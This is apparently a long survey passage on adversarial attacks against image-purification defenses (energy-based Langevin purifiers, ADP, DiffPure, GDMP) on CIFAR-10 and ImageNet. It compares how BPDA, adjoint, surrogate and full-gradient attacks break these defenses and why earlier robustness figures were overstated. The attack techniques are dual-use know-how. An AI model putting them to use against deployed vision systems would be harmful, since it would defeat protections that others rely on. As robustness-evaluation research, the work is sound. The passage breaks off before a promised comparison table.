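*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain failures in robot control, where contact between objects makes the outcome jump. The paper also points out that the wrong estimate has zero variance, since every sample is identical. An attacker who checked whether the gradient had converged after 20 chains would therefore conclude that it had.

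*Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (Lee, Yu and Yang, 2018) derives the missing term for averages of functions that are smooth within separate regions but may jump at the boundaries. The gradient of such an average is the average of the ordinary gradients inside the regions plus an integral over the boundaries, which measures the effect of moving samples across them. Leaving out the integral gives the wrong gradient even though the boundaries have zero volume.

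Their counterexample uses a model whose prediction jumps when an unobserved number changes sign, and fits a Gaussian with adjustable mean θ to that number. With their values, the true gradient of the objective is −θ − 10.5 n(θ), where n is the standard normal density, while the ordinary gradients average to −θ. At θ = 0 the true gradient is about −4.2 but the average is 0, so a search that follows the average stops there, although the objective is highest near θ = −1.45.

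EOT therefore relies on an identity, ∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))], that holds only under certain conditions. Suh and colleagues show that it holds for a simulated system if each step is locally Lipschitz, which rules out jumps, and the final cost has a continuous derivative. A Langevin step uses the energy's gradient, ∇U. With LeakyReLU activations, ∇U jumps where an activation changes slope, so the step violates the first requirement. With SoftLeakyReLU, ∇U is continuous and the steps satisfy it. The base classifier's activations also have abrupt changes in slope, but its output is continuous, and averaging over Gaussian noise smooths out those changes without leaving a term out of the gradient.

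### What a crease does to a Langevin chain

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Suh and colleagues discuss image purifiers, so applying their results to the Langevin chain is an inference. The mechanism can be worked out in one dimension with the energy U(x) = c|x|. Its slope is −c to the left of zero and c to the right, so the chain always drifts toward the crease at zero. Two chains that start close together and receive the same noise move in parallel while they are on the same side, so the gap between them stays the same. When they are on opposite sides, the energy pushes them toward each other by cτ² in one step, however small the gap is.

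The chance of being on opposite sides is proportional to the gap, and the push has a fixed size, so on average the gap shrinks in proportion to its size. The derivative of the average is therefore less than 1, while the derivative along a single chain stays at exactly 1. The table compares the two derivatives after 1,500 steps with τ = 0.01 for a chain that starts at the crease. The last column comes from solving the corresponding diffusion equation, which treats the steps as very small.

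| Slope c on each side | Derivative along each chain | Derivative of the average end position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 |

With a slope of 10, the purifier removes about 99% of a small change on average, but the exact gradient along every chain indicates that it removes nothing. Finite gaps can also widen at creases that bend the other way, which may explain why Hill and colleagues measured chaotic separation in a network whose step Jacobian is the identity.

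In more than one dimension, the missing term can reverse the direction in which PGD should move a pixel. Suppose a sharp crease holds the sum of two pixel values almost fixed, so the purifier erases changes to the sum and preserves changes to the difference. Let the classifier's gradient be v = (1, 0.2). The gradient along each chain is also (1, 0.2), so PGD raises both pixels by the same amount. This changes only the sum, so the purifier erases it. The gradient of the average is (0.4, −0.4). With this gradient, PGD would raise the first pixel and lower the second, and the purifier would preserve the change.

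More attack replicates would not correct this error, because all the chains agree on the wrong direction.

### How smooth the activation must be

Replacing the bend with a very narrow curve satisfies the mathematical condition but may not help in practice. Suh and colleagues call this problem empirical bias. Their example is a random number that equals 1/β with a small probability β and is otherwise 0. Its mean is 1, but with β = 0.001, a sample of 20 is all zeros 98% of the time. The estimated mean is then 0, with no apparent uncertainty.

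The width e determines how much this problem affects SoftLeakyReLU. In the first layer, the noise added at each Langevin step changes the input to a unit with a weight vector of length 1 by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, the same as e. A chain that crosses the curved band therefore often lands inside it, and its Jacobian then includes the curvature. If e were 0.00001, the second derivative would peak at 49,000, but chains would jump over the band on nearly every crossing, so most gradients would resemble the identity gradient and a few would be enormous. This suggests that 0.01 is a sensible width, although Du and colleagues do not compare it with others.

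Smoothness can also cause problems. *PIPPS* (2019) reports that the variance of backpropagated gradients can explode in chaotic systems, and suggests that piecewise-linear activations work well in deep learning partly because they are less prone to chaos. A Langevin chain with a LeakyReLU energy is an extreme case, since its gradients cannot explode or vanish, but only because they leave out the curvature. The smooth EBM's gradients could in principle explode, but they remained informative enough for Du and colleagues' attack to succeed on most images.

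### Attacking the original network

Some estimators give the right gradient of the average even when the energy gradient jumps. The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, uses only the final output and the noise. For a Langevin chain that starts at x, it takes the form

∇E[f(x̂)] = E[f(x̂) z(0)] / τ

where x̂ is the purified image, f is any single output of the classifier, and z(0) is the noise in the first step. The formula holds for a LeakyReLU energy unless x lies exactly on a crease. If outputs tend to be higher when the first step's noise brightened a certain pixel, then brightening that pixel in the input would have the same effect. No backward pass through the chain is necessary.

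The drawback is variance, which can grow with the number of dimensions and with every part of the output unrelated to the change under study (*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, 2019). Subtracting a constant baseline from f reduces the variance without biasing the result.

Suppose the output varies by about 1 from chain to chain, and changing each of the 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 in its best direction would raise the average output by 1. The typical gradient component is then about 0.01, while the estimate from one chain has a standard deviation of about 100, even with a baseline. Getting 54% of the signs right would take about a million chains. At the speed Hill and colleagues report, a single attack step would take a day and a half on one graphics card.

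Using the noise from many steps might reduce the computing resources needed. *No-propagate algorithm for linear responses of random chaotic systems* (2023) estimates the derivative of an average without a backward pass, and demonstrates this on a chaotic 50-layer network with only nine variables per layer. The method requires noise at every layer, so adding noise to a network that has none introduces an error. A Langevin chain already has noise at every step, but it has 3,072 variables rather than nine.

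Suh and colleagues use backpropagated gradients where the system is smooth and score-function estimates near jumps. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, found that this method needs careful tuning for each task because the score-function estimates are noisy. They propose a test for hidden jumps that takes less computation. If a smooth function's output varies a lot from sample to sample, its gradient should vary too, so an unusually steady gradient when the output varies suggests a hidden jump.

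Onoda and colleagues also conclude that variance is often a larger problem in practice than jumps. On standard robot control tasks, they got strong results by weighting the two estimators according to their variance at each time step, without testing for jumps. No comparable experiment exists for the original Langevin purifier, so it is unknown how much error its creases cause in an attack.

An attacker could also keep the original weights and smooth the activation only in the backward pass. The forward pass would run the real LeakyReLU chain and save its images, and the backward pass would compute each Hessian as if the network used SoftLeakyReLU. This form of BPDA, whose substitute includes curvature, would test the published defense without retraining it. It remains untested, and Du and colleagues leave defenses with non-smooth activations to future work.

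## How the robust accuracy of the long-run energy-based defense changed

Hill and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 54.90% for the original LeakyReLU EBM in 2021, and Du and colleagues reported 6.08% for the smooth EBM in 2026. Du and colleagues compare the two figures directly when they summarize their results, although the figures belong to different networks. They also attacked both models with BPDA and EOT, which lets a reader separate the effect of the new attack from the effect of the new model.

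| Model and year of test | Attack | Bound | Images | Attack / defense chains | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original EBM, 2021 | BPDA+EOT | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10,000 | 15 / 150 | 84.12% | 54.90% |
| Original EBM, 2026 | BPDA+EOT, adaptive steps | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 510 | 20 / 50 | 81.12% | 53.50% |
| Smooth EBM, 2026 | BPDA+EOT, adaptive steps | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 510 | 20 / 50 | 84.51% | 55.10% |
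| Smooth EBM, 2026 | BPDA+EOT | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 510 | 20 / 50 | 84.51% | 49.80% |
| Smooth EBM, 2026 | Full-gradient PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 510 | 20 / 50 | 84.51% | 6.08% |
| Smooth EBM, 2026 | Full-gradient PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 510 | 20 / 1 | 75.88% | 8.43% |
| Smooth EBM, 2026 | BPDA+EOT | ℓ2, 0.5 | 510 | 20 / 50 | 84.51% | 73.13% |
| Smooth EBM, 2026 | Full-gradient PGD | ℓ2, 0.5 | 510 | 20 / 50 | 84.51% | 41.76% |

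All rows are for CIFAR-10, with 1,500 Langevin steps run before a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. Attacks not marked as adaptive use a fixed step size.

### One model under two gradients

The fall from 49.80% to 6.08% measures the effect of the gradient, because the two attacks differed only in the backward pass. Both targeted the same EBM and classifier, on the same 510 images and with the same bound. Both took 100 steps of 2/255 and averaged 20 chains per gradient, and Du and colleagues labeled the last image of each attack with 50 new chains.

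The defended classifier labels 431 of the 510 images correctly before any attack, 254 after BPDA and 31 after the full-gradient attack. At least 223 of the images that survived BPDA therefore had an adversarial example within the bound that BPDA failed to find. With BPDA alone, the defense would have appeared robust on about eight times as many images as it did under the full-gradient attack.

APGD's adaptive step size did not make up for the derivative missing from BPDA. With the adaptive rule, BPDA left the smooth EBM at 55.10% robust accuracy, about 5 points higher than with fixed steps. The full-gradient attack gave 6.08% with either rule. Du and colleagues do not explain why the adaptive rule weakened BPDA. Perhaps steps along a poor gradient often fail to raise the loss, so the rule shrinks the step size too early.

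The ℓ2 results show the same effect at a much tighter bound, which limits the total length of the change to 0.5. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, a change of that length moves each by only 2.3/255, whereas moving every value by 8/255 gives a total length of 1.74. Full gradients still lowered accuracy from 73.13% to 41.76%, so about half of the images that the defense normally labels correctly were misclassified under this smaller attack. Hill and colleagues relied on BPDA when they found their purifier more robust than adversarial training under ℓ2, and the results for the smooth EBM show that BPDA can overstate ℓ2 robustness by 31 points.

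### How precise the new figures are

With 510 test images, the 95% margin of error is about ±2 points at 6.08% accuracy and ±4 points at 49.80%. The smooth EBM's accuracy on all 10,000 images would probably have been between 4% and 8.5% under the same attack. The choice of images cannot explain the drop of almost 44 points, which is about ten times its own margin of error.

The sample does not appear unusually difficult either. Without purification, the classifier labels 95.10% of the 510 images correctly, close to the 95.30% that Hill and colleagues measured for their classifier.

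The random chains add further variation. Du and colleagues measured the natural accuracy of the smooth EBM again in a separate experiment with APGD and got 85.69% with 50 chains instead of 84.51%, a difference of six images. With one chain, the two measurements were 72.16% and 75.88%. Differences of a point or two between rows of the table therefore mean very little.

These margins don't include variation between training runs. Du and colleagues report results for one smooth EBM, and another training run might produce a somewhat more or less robust model. Such variation doesn't affect the comparison between the two attacks, which uses the same weights, but it limits what can be inferred about the original model from a single retrained one.

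MEFA is a preprint. Its second author, Mitch Hill, led the original work on the defense, and its first author, Yuan Du, co-authored *EBM Life Cycle* (Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which describes a later energy-based purifier. Their experience makes it less likely that the retraining went wrong through a misunderstanding of the method, and they had no obvious reason to make the defense look bad. But MEFA is not an independent replication. Another group could check its results by attacking the same smooth EBM with their own code.

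### The original and smooth models compared

Du and colleagues obtained the 53.50% for the original EBM with adaptive steps, so the comparable figure for the smooth EBM is 55.10%, not 49.80%. The next table gives both models' accuracy under the attack with adaptive steps.

| Model | Natural, 1 chain | Natural, 50 chains | Robust, 1 chain | Robust, 50 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original EBM | 70.00% | 81.12% | 55.29% | 53.50% |
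| Smooth EBM | 75.88% | 84.51% | 56.67% | 55.10% |

The two models perform similarly. The smooth EBM is more accurate on natural images, by about 6 points with one chain and 3 with 50, and slightly more accurate under attack. With 50 chains, the original model's robust accuracy is about 66% of its natural accuracy, and the smooth model's is about 65%. Changing the activation therefore did not make the model visibly weaker under BPDA.

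The re-test also supports the original BPDA measurement of 54.90%. Du and colleagues used a different attack schedule, fewer images and a separate scoring stage, and their result was 1.4 points lower, well within the sampling error. It would still be a mistake to treat 54.90% as close to the accuracy under the best possible attack.

The difference between 54.90% and 49.80% cannot be attributed to a single cause, because the model, images, number of attack steps, number of chains and scoring all changed. Between the 54.90% and 6.08% results, the gradient changed as well.

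### Has anyone broken the original model?

A defender of the 2021 result can fairly object that Du and colleagues broke a model they had retrained themselves. The lowest robust accuracy they report for the original EBM is 53.50%. Retraining changed every weight in the energy network and made its energy function smooth. The smooth sampler might be less chaotic than the original, which would make its gradients more useful to an attacker, but Du and colleagues do not report a Lyapunov exponent for it.

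The reply is that differentiating through the original model's chain gives the same gradient as BPDA, so the model's gradients are uninformative by construction. The re-test therefore repeated the 2021 method with a different budget and could not show whether a gradient that includes curvature would break the model. The smooth EBM scored 55.10% under the same attack but had adversarial examples for at least 94% of the images, so a BPDA result of this size can greatly overstate robustness.

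This reply undermines the evidence for robustness, but it doesn't prove that the original model is as weak as the smooth EBM. Of the 281 images that survived adaptive BPDA on the smooth EBM, at least 250 (89%) fell to an attack using full gradients. If the same proportion of the original model's survivors were vulnerable, its accuracy would also be about 6%. This assumes that BPDA misses adversarial examples at the same rate on both models, and the BPDA scores alone are not enough to establish that.

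Still, the two models have the same structure, natural accuracies within a few points of each other and nearly the same accuracy under BPDA. If the objection were right and the original were about 50% robust, changing the activation, mostly for inputs between −0.01 and 0.01, would have to remove nearly all the robustness without changing either of these accuracies much. This is possible, but the simpler explanation is that both models are fragile and that only the smooth one gives an attacker a usable gradient.

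### Two tests of the original model

Du and colleagues do not report a transfer test, which would be the easiest way to learn more. An evaluator would take the 510 images that the full-gradient attack produced against the smooth EBM, purify them with the original EBM and label them with 50 new chains. This needs no gradients and would take about four hours at the reported re-scoring speed of 27 seconds per image.

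If the original model's accuracy on these images were far below 53.50%, the objection would fail. An adversarial example counts however the attacker found it, so the lower figure would be a new upper limit on the original EBM's robust accuracy. An evaluator could lower the limit further by counting an image as robust only if the model classified it correctly under both the transferred attack and BPDA. For instance, if the transferred attack succeeded on half of the images that withstood BPDA, the limit would be about 27%.

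A high accuracy would be much harder to interpret. It might mean that the original model is more robust, or only that the attack relied on details of the smooth model's energy. Attacks often lose strength when moved to another network, as in the experiment by Mądry and colleagues with an ordinarily trained copy. As a control, the evaluator could also transfer the images that BPDA produced against the smooth EBM. If the full-gradient images lowered the original model's accuracy more than the BPDA images did, the full-gradient attack's extra strength would come from weaknesses that the two models share, even if neither set reduced accuracy below 53.50%.

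The other test attacks the original EBM directly and smooths the activation only in the backward pass. Du and colleagues do not report this test either. It would need about as much computation as their full attack.

A large drop would show that the original model is vulnerable and that the missing curvature had hidden the weakness. It would be stronger evidence of why BPDA failed than a successful transfer, because the attack would use the original weights and sampling path. If accuracy stayed near 53.50%, the substitute might be at fault. A very narrow curve would rarely affect the gradient and a very wide one would describe a different energy, so the evaluator would need to try several widths. It would also help to check the gradient by comparing the predicted effect of a small pixel change with the measured change in the average logits. The result would support the original model's robustness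 only if the gradient passed that check and the attack still failed.

### Langevin purifiers before and after 2021

Srinivasan and colleagues purified images with Langevin dynamics before the 2021 defense did. Their method, MALADE, had a robust accuracy of 0.48%, which helps explain why the 2021 defense's 54.90% looked like a breakthrough for this kind of defense. Hill and colleagues give no natural accuracy for MALADE, so the 0.48% figure is useful mainly as history.

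The next version of the defense came in 2022. The 2021 EBM produces stable images for 100,000 steps or more, but the defense needs fewer than 2,000. In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill and colleagues therefore trained what they call midrun models, which only had to stay stable for the length of a defensive chain.

Hill and colleagues keep a bank of images during training and run about 100 Langevin steps on a batch from it at each update. After each update, an image has a 5% chance of being replaced by a fresh one from a pretrained image generator, so on average it goes through 2,000 steps before it leaves the bank. Late in training, the learning rate is so low that the energy network barely changes over those 2,000 steps, and the many short runs therefore approximate one long chain. Starting from generated images also allowed them to train on ImageNet, whose pictures are too varied for a fixed bank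 to represent.

On CIFAR-10, the new purifier reached 56.7% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 under BPDA with EOT, measured on 5,000 images. This was 1.8 points higher than in 2021, but natural accuracy fell about 5 points to 79%. On ImageNet, with 200 Langevin steps and a smaller bound of 2/255, natural accuracy was 68.4% and robust accuracy was 41.8%. Two adversarially trained networks compared at the same bound each had 43.39% robust accuracy, but lower natural accuracies of 60.9% and 64.4%.

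*EBM Life Cycle* describes the 2021 defense as a notable exception to the rule that adaptive attacks break preprocessing defenses. The full-gradient result for the smooth EBM weakens that claim. It also casts doubt on the midrun figures, which depend on the same approximation, but Du and colleagues attacked only the 1,500-step design from 2021, so the size of the error for midrun models is unknown. Full gradients might not help immediately, because the energy networks in *EBM Life Cycle* use the structure of image discriminators, which often have ReLU or LeakyReLU activations. If these networks have them too, differentiating through the chain would again return the identity gradient, and an evaluator would have to smooth the network first.

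Mitchell's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense using Energy-Based Image Models* (2022), extended the defense to other datasets and to image segmentation, where a network labels each pixel instead of the whole picture. In one experiment, Mitchell used a midrun model trained on ImageNet to defend a classifier of flower pictures and tested the defense with BPDA.

Mitchell also added a network called the Fixer between the Langevin chain and the classifier. Sampling leaves coarse flaws in an image that can cause classification mistakes even without an attack, and the Fixer learns to repair them. He trained it first to reduce pixel error and then to reduce a perceptual loss, which compares images by their visual features. An attacker can easily differentiate through the Fixer, so the Langevin chain remains the difficult part of a full-gradient attack.

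Crum, Sunny and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether faster sampling on future quantum computers would produce better models. In *Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI*, they proposed robustness to attacks as one way to measure the benefit. In place of a quantum computer, they used more ordinary computation for sampling during training. They trained five EBMs on CIFAR-10, with 50, 75, 100, 150 and 200 Langevin steps per update, and used each to purify images with 1,500 steps.

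Crum and colleagues mostly tested with PGD on the base classifier alone, which ignores the purifier. They attacked 1,000 images at bounds of up to 11/255 and averaged 150 chains for each label. EBMs trained with more steps per update restored more of the correct labels. The team then fitted a straight line to estimate how many steps per update would make accuracy on purified attacked images match the classifier's accuracy on clean ones. The line gives 553 steps at 8/255, but 655 at 7/255 and 419 at 11/255. All of these estimates lie beyond the longest run in the experiment, and they are too noisy to use as targets, because defending against a stronger attack should not take fewer steps.

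Crum and colleagues also ran BPDA with EOT at 8/255, which substantially reduced the accuracy of every model, though the EBMs trained for longer were more robust to it. Natural accuracy also rose with training length, which accounts for some of the improvement, since images misclassified without an attack can't count towards robust accuracy. The rest could come from better purification or from a sampler that BPDA's identity function approximates less well. They did not use full gradients, so their results can't separate these explanations. On the smooth EBM, BPDA missed adversarial examples for more than 40% of the images, an error large enough to hide or reverse a modest trend between models.

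## Re-evaluations of score-based and diffusion purifiers

Du and colleagues had to retrain the long-run Langevin defense's energy network to get useful gradients for their attack. Score-based and diffusion purifiers also move an image in small steps toward more probable images, but their networks output the direction of each step directly, so an attacker can differentiate the published model without retraining it. When evaluators did this, measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by roughly 25 to 50 percentage points.

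### ADP, a purifier with a learned score

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, considered a Langevin defense of more than 1,000 steps too slow to be practical. Their alternative, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), takes at most ten steps. It replaces the energy with a network s(x) that estimates the score, the gradient of log p(x), which equals −∇U(x) for an energy-based model.

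Yoon and colleagues train the score network s by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image x and adjusting the weights until x̃ + σ² s(x̃) is close to x, where x̃ is the noisy image. The score therefore points from a noisy image toward a clean one. They use 232 noise levels for CIFAR-10. They argue that learning the score suits purification better than fitting an energy, because a purifier uses only the gradient, and an energy network can be fairly accurate even when its gradient is not.

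To purify an image, ADP adds noise once and then follows the score:

x(0) = x + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25

x(i+1) = x(i) + α(i) s(x(i))

ξ is the only source of randomness. The step size α(i) depends on how quickly the score changes along its own direction, and measuring this requires a second evaluation of the network. ADP repeats the procedure ten times and averages the classifier's probabilities.

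Yoon and colleagues injected noise about eight times as large as ε, which they intended to drown out the attacker's pattern. They tested several noise levels with BPDA.

| Noise added (σ) | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA+EOT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.35% | 6.08% |
| 0.10 | 93.09% | 41.06% |
| 0.15 | 90.36% | 57.73% |
| 0.25 | 86.14% | 70.01% |
| 0.40 | 77.41% | 69.67% |

Lengthening the attack from 40 steps to 100 lowered accuracy under attack from 70.01% to 69.71%, and later evaluations compare against the lower figure. The table is ambiguous in the same way as the Langevin defense's curve of accuracy against chain length. More noise may remove more of the attack, but it also moves the purifier further from the identity function.

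A result in the original ADP paper already suggested that BPDA was too weak. Without injected noise, ADP kept 76.87% accuracy under BPDA but only 47.6% under SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the defense's outputs alone. SPSA uses less information than BPDA, so it should not have lowered accuracy by 29 points more.

With injected noise, accuracy under SPSA was 80.80%, but the noise may have disabled the attack rather than fixed the weakness it had exposed. SPSA compares the loss at nearby images, and fresh noise in every evaluation can obscure the small differences in loss.

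### Two measurements near 33%

Yoon and colleagues list a full-gradient attack but give no CIFAR-10 result for it. Croce and colleagues pointed out that ADP doesn't need BPDA, because it consists of a few forward passes through ordinary networks. They differentiated the whole defense and measured 33.7% robust accuracy. A year later, Lee and Kim (2023) measured 33.48% in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*.

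| Tested by | Gradient | Attack (steps × samples) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | BPDA | 100 × 15 | 69.71% |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | 100 × 20 | 66.91% |
| Lee and Kim | Full | AutoAttack, 100 × 20 | 59.53% |
| Croce and colleagues | Full | APGD, 10 × 200 | 33.7% |
| Lee and Kim | Full | PGD, 200 × 20 | 33.48% |

Both teams are unlikely to have reached the same result through a mistake in the attack code or a lucky choice of settings, because they divided their computation in opposite ways. Croce and colleagues took ten steps with very accurate gradients, while Lee and Kim took 200 steps with noisier ones. Neither team had designed the defense. Lee and Kim also came within three points of the original BPDA figure, so a badly reproduced model is unlikely to explain the fall to 33%.

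The match to within 0.2 points is partly luck, since the 95% margins of error are about 3 and 4 points with 1,000 and 512 test images. Lee and Kim also cite the earlier study, so they could have known what figure to expect. Two similar attacks can also miss the same weakness, so about 33% is still an upper limit. Even so, the evidence is stronger than for the smooth EBM, whose 6.08% comes from one team that had retrained the model.

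### Adding noise and removing it again

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, has two stages. The first shrinks the image slightly and adds a large amount of noise:

x(t*) = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ξ

Here ξ is standard Gaussian noise, and a falls from 1 toward 0 as the diffusion time t* rises from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues use t* = 0.1, so a is about 0.9 and the noise is more than five times as large as the attacker's maximum change. The second stage removes the noise in 100 steps. Each step follows a learned score for the current noise level and adds a little fresh noise.

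Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of natural and attacked images grow more alike as the first stage of purification adds noise. This doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label the denoised images correctly, since enough noise also erases the class. They chose the diffusion time t*, which sets the amount of noise, as a compromise between removing the attack and preserving the class.

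Nie and colleagues reported 89.02% natural accuracy, 81.40% under BPDA and 70.64% under AutoAttack, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size in their comparison, without extra data. For their main result they used the adjoint method, which they describe as giving full gradients, whereas most earlier authors relied on BPDA.

### Where the adjoint method and the surrogate process err

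The adjoint method treats denoising as a continuous process governed by a stochastic differential equation. A second equation describes how the gradient changes along the same path. The attacker starts from the purified image and the classifier's gradient, then solves both equations back to the noisy image, reusing the original noise. The attacker stores only the noise from the forward pass, so memory use stays constant.

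The solver's weakness is that it has to reconstruct the path from its end. Suppose each forward step shrinks the distance to some point by 5%. A simple solver running backward increases that distance by 5% per step, but 0.95 × 1.05 is 0.9975, so after 100 steps it recovers only 78% of the original distance. The solver then computes derivatives at images the defense never produced. Smaller steps reduce this error, and checkpointing avoids it by replaying the stored images.

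Lee and Kim instead proposed the surrogate process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. This gives the exact gradient of the surrogate, which is a different purifier from the original, so a change that works against the surrogate may fail against the original. They tested both methods on DiffPure and on a variant whose denoising steps are deterministic.

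| Purifier | Gradient | Denoising steps in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Adjoint | 100 | 74.38% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate | 10 | 50.12% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate | 4 | 62.93% |
| Deterministic, 10 steps | Adjoint | 10 | 70.47% |
| Deterministic, 10 steps | Full | 10 | 35.96% |
| Deterministic, 10 steps | Surrogate | 4 | 36.41% |

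The deterministic variant allows the most controlled comparison, because its ten steps fit in memory and only the method of computing the gradient changes. The adjoint method overstated robust accuracy by 34.5 points, while a four-step surrogate was almost as effective as the full gradient. For DiffPure itself, even the crudest surrogate was more effective than the adjoint method.

A surrogate that matches the purifier more closely doesn't always make the attack stronger. When Lee and Kim raised the injected noise from 100 diffusion steps to 200, adding denoising steps to the attack sometimes weakened it. They also tested a defense that purifies each image five times in a row, and the attack worked best when it used only three purification rounds.

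Their own defense purifies each image eight times, with 470 denoising steps in total. The strongest of six surrogates used only seven steps and reduced accuracy to 55.82%. That surrogate skips nearly all of the defense's computation, so a full-gradient attack might do considerably better.

### What guidance did to GDMP

GDMP, another diffusion purifier, purifies an image four times with less noise each time. It also uses guidance, which pulls the image toward the original input to preserve its content. Its reported accuracy under BPDA was high, and Lee and Kim measured 75.59% when they reproduced the result. With a surrogate that took six denoising steps per round instead of 36, they measured 24.06%. They then changed the guidance and repeated both attacks.

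| Guidance | Natural accuracy | BPDA | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under the surrogate attack, the version with the highest natural accuracy is by far the weakest of the three, probably because guidance pulls the sample toward an input that already contains the attack. Under BPDA the three versions look equally robust, so a designer who tuned the defense with BPDA would have chosen this version for its accuracy and made the defense worse without noticing.

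### Why the figures for DiffPure disagree

The table below lists ten robust accuracies for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, ranging from 17% to 86%. It includes results from *ADBM* by Li and colleagues and *DiffBreak* by Kassis and colleagues. The attack averaged 20 chains per gradient in every row but the last two.

| Tested by | Gradient | Attack and scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
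| Du and colleagues | BPDA | PGD, 100 steps; average of 50 runs | 86.08% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD, 200 steps | 74.38% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | AutoAttack, 100 steps | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | Full | 200 steps | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | Full | APGD, 100 steps; average of 50 runs | 42.75% |
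| Du and colleagues | Full | PGD, 100 steps; average of 50 runs | 41.76% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full | AutoAttack; majority of ten runs | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full | AutoAttack; any error in ten runs | 17.19% |

(The text of MEFA swaps the labels of the APGD and PGD results, but its tables give them as here.)

The largest differences come from how the attack computes the gradient. BPDA and the adjoint method give robust accuracies of 70% or more, while PGD with a surrogate or full gradient gives between 41% and 47%. In the lower group, Li and colleagues tested 512 images and Du and colleagues 510, so the 4-point gap between their results is well within sampling error. Scoring also explains a little of the gap, since Du and colleagues got 43.53% when they decided each label from a single run.

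The numbers of attack steps and replicates matter mainly when they are low. Liu and colleagues measured 55.96% with 20 steps and ten samples per step, using a twentieth of Li and colleagues' gradient computations. Li and colleagues found no further gain beyond 200 steps or 20 replicates.

The 17.19% figure is a low outlier because the evaluation counted a single error in ten runs as a break. With majority voting, the same evaluation gave 39.45%, which agrees with the other full-gradient results.

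DiffAttack's original robust accuracy of 46.88% for the continuous-time purifier seems to belong near the lower group, but the re-scored figure of 61.57% does not. According to Du and colleagues, the attack still relies on the adjoint method for this purifier and adds a second loss that rewards disturbing the intermediate images. That loss may also make the attack less focused on changing the label. For the discrete-time purifier, robust accuracy was 67.65% under re-scored DiffAttack and 35.48% under full-gradient PGD.

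Du and colleagues also re-scored attacks that used the adjoint method and the surrogate process. The adjoint attack barely lowered accuracy, from 93.33% on natural images to 91.67%. They give the sample as 100 images, but the percentages fit 60, in which case the attack reduced the number of correctly classified images by one. The surrogate attack left 50.59% accuracy on 510 images and took about 4 minutes per image, compared with 18 for full gradients and 23 for the adjoint method. Natural accuracy was also lower in the surrogate run, at 87.06%, which Du and colleagues attribute to its shorter denoising, so the attack's 8-point disadvantage does not reflect gradient quality alone.

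These results reverse the original ranking of defenses. Under PGD, Lee and Kim measured 46.84% accuracy for DiffPure and 66.01% for an adversarially trained network of the same size as DiffPure's classifier. They also found that adding a diffusion purifier lowered the accuracy of one adversarially trained classifier from 69.03% to 58.24%, whereas Nie and colleagues had found that purification made such a classifier more robust.

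Re-evaluation also found lower robust accuracy for DiffPure on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Nie and colleagues reported 40.93% with a ResNet-50 classifier, while Du and colleagues measured 22% with full gradients. The 22% figure is based on only 100 images, so its margin of error is about 8 points.

### Why PGD beat AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the usual standard for evaluating deterministic classifiers, but Lee and Kim found it much weaker than PGD with EOT against purifiers. The gap was 17 points for DiffPure and 26 for ADP. At an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, the gaps were smaller, at 2 and 6 points respectively.

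PGD ran for 200 steps and AutoAttack for 100, but this can't explain much, because Du and colleagues reached 41.76% with only 100 steps. The step-size rule is not a convincing explanation either. The version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses consists of two APGD attacks with different losses, and APGD alone matched PGD on ADP in Croce and colleagues' test and on DiffPure in Du and colleagues' test.

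The more likely cause is what AutoAttack does before and after those attacks. Croce and colleagues note that it returns the original image if the classifier already mislabels it or if the attack fails, and that it stops raising the loss once it finds an error. These rules save time on a deterministic classifier. With a random purifier, they can go wrong in three ways:

- The purifier mislabels a natural image by chance, so AutoAttack never attacks it.
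- An early, weak perturbation causes an error by chance, so AutoAttack stops there.
- The attack finds a perturbation that fools the defense in 40% of runs but not in the run that counts, so AutoAttack discards it.

In each case, an evaluator who purifies the returned image with new noise will probably get the right label. PGD runs all its steps and returns the final image.

Lee and Kim did not test these rules separately, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, the gap between the two attacks should widen as the purifier adds more noise, and Lee and Kim found that it did. The explanation also fits the 39.45% that Kassis and colleagues got with AutoAttack, because they checked each candidate with ten purifications, so chance had less influence on when the attack stopped.

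### The BPDA gap for two kinds of sampler

BPDA overstated the robust accuracy of the smooth EBM and DiffPure by 44 points each. The next table compares these results with those for other purifiers. The second accuracy column is from full-gradient attacks, except for GDMP, where Lee and Kim used a surrogate.

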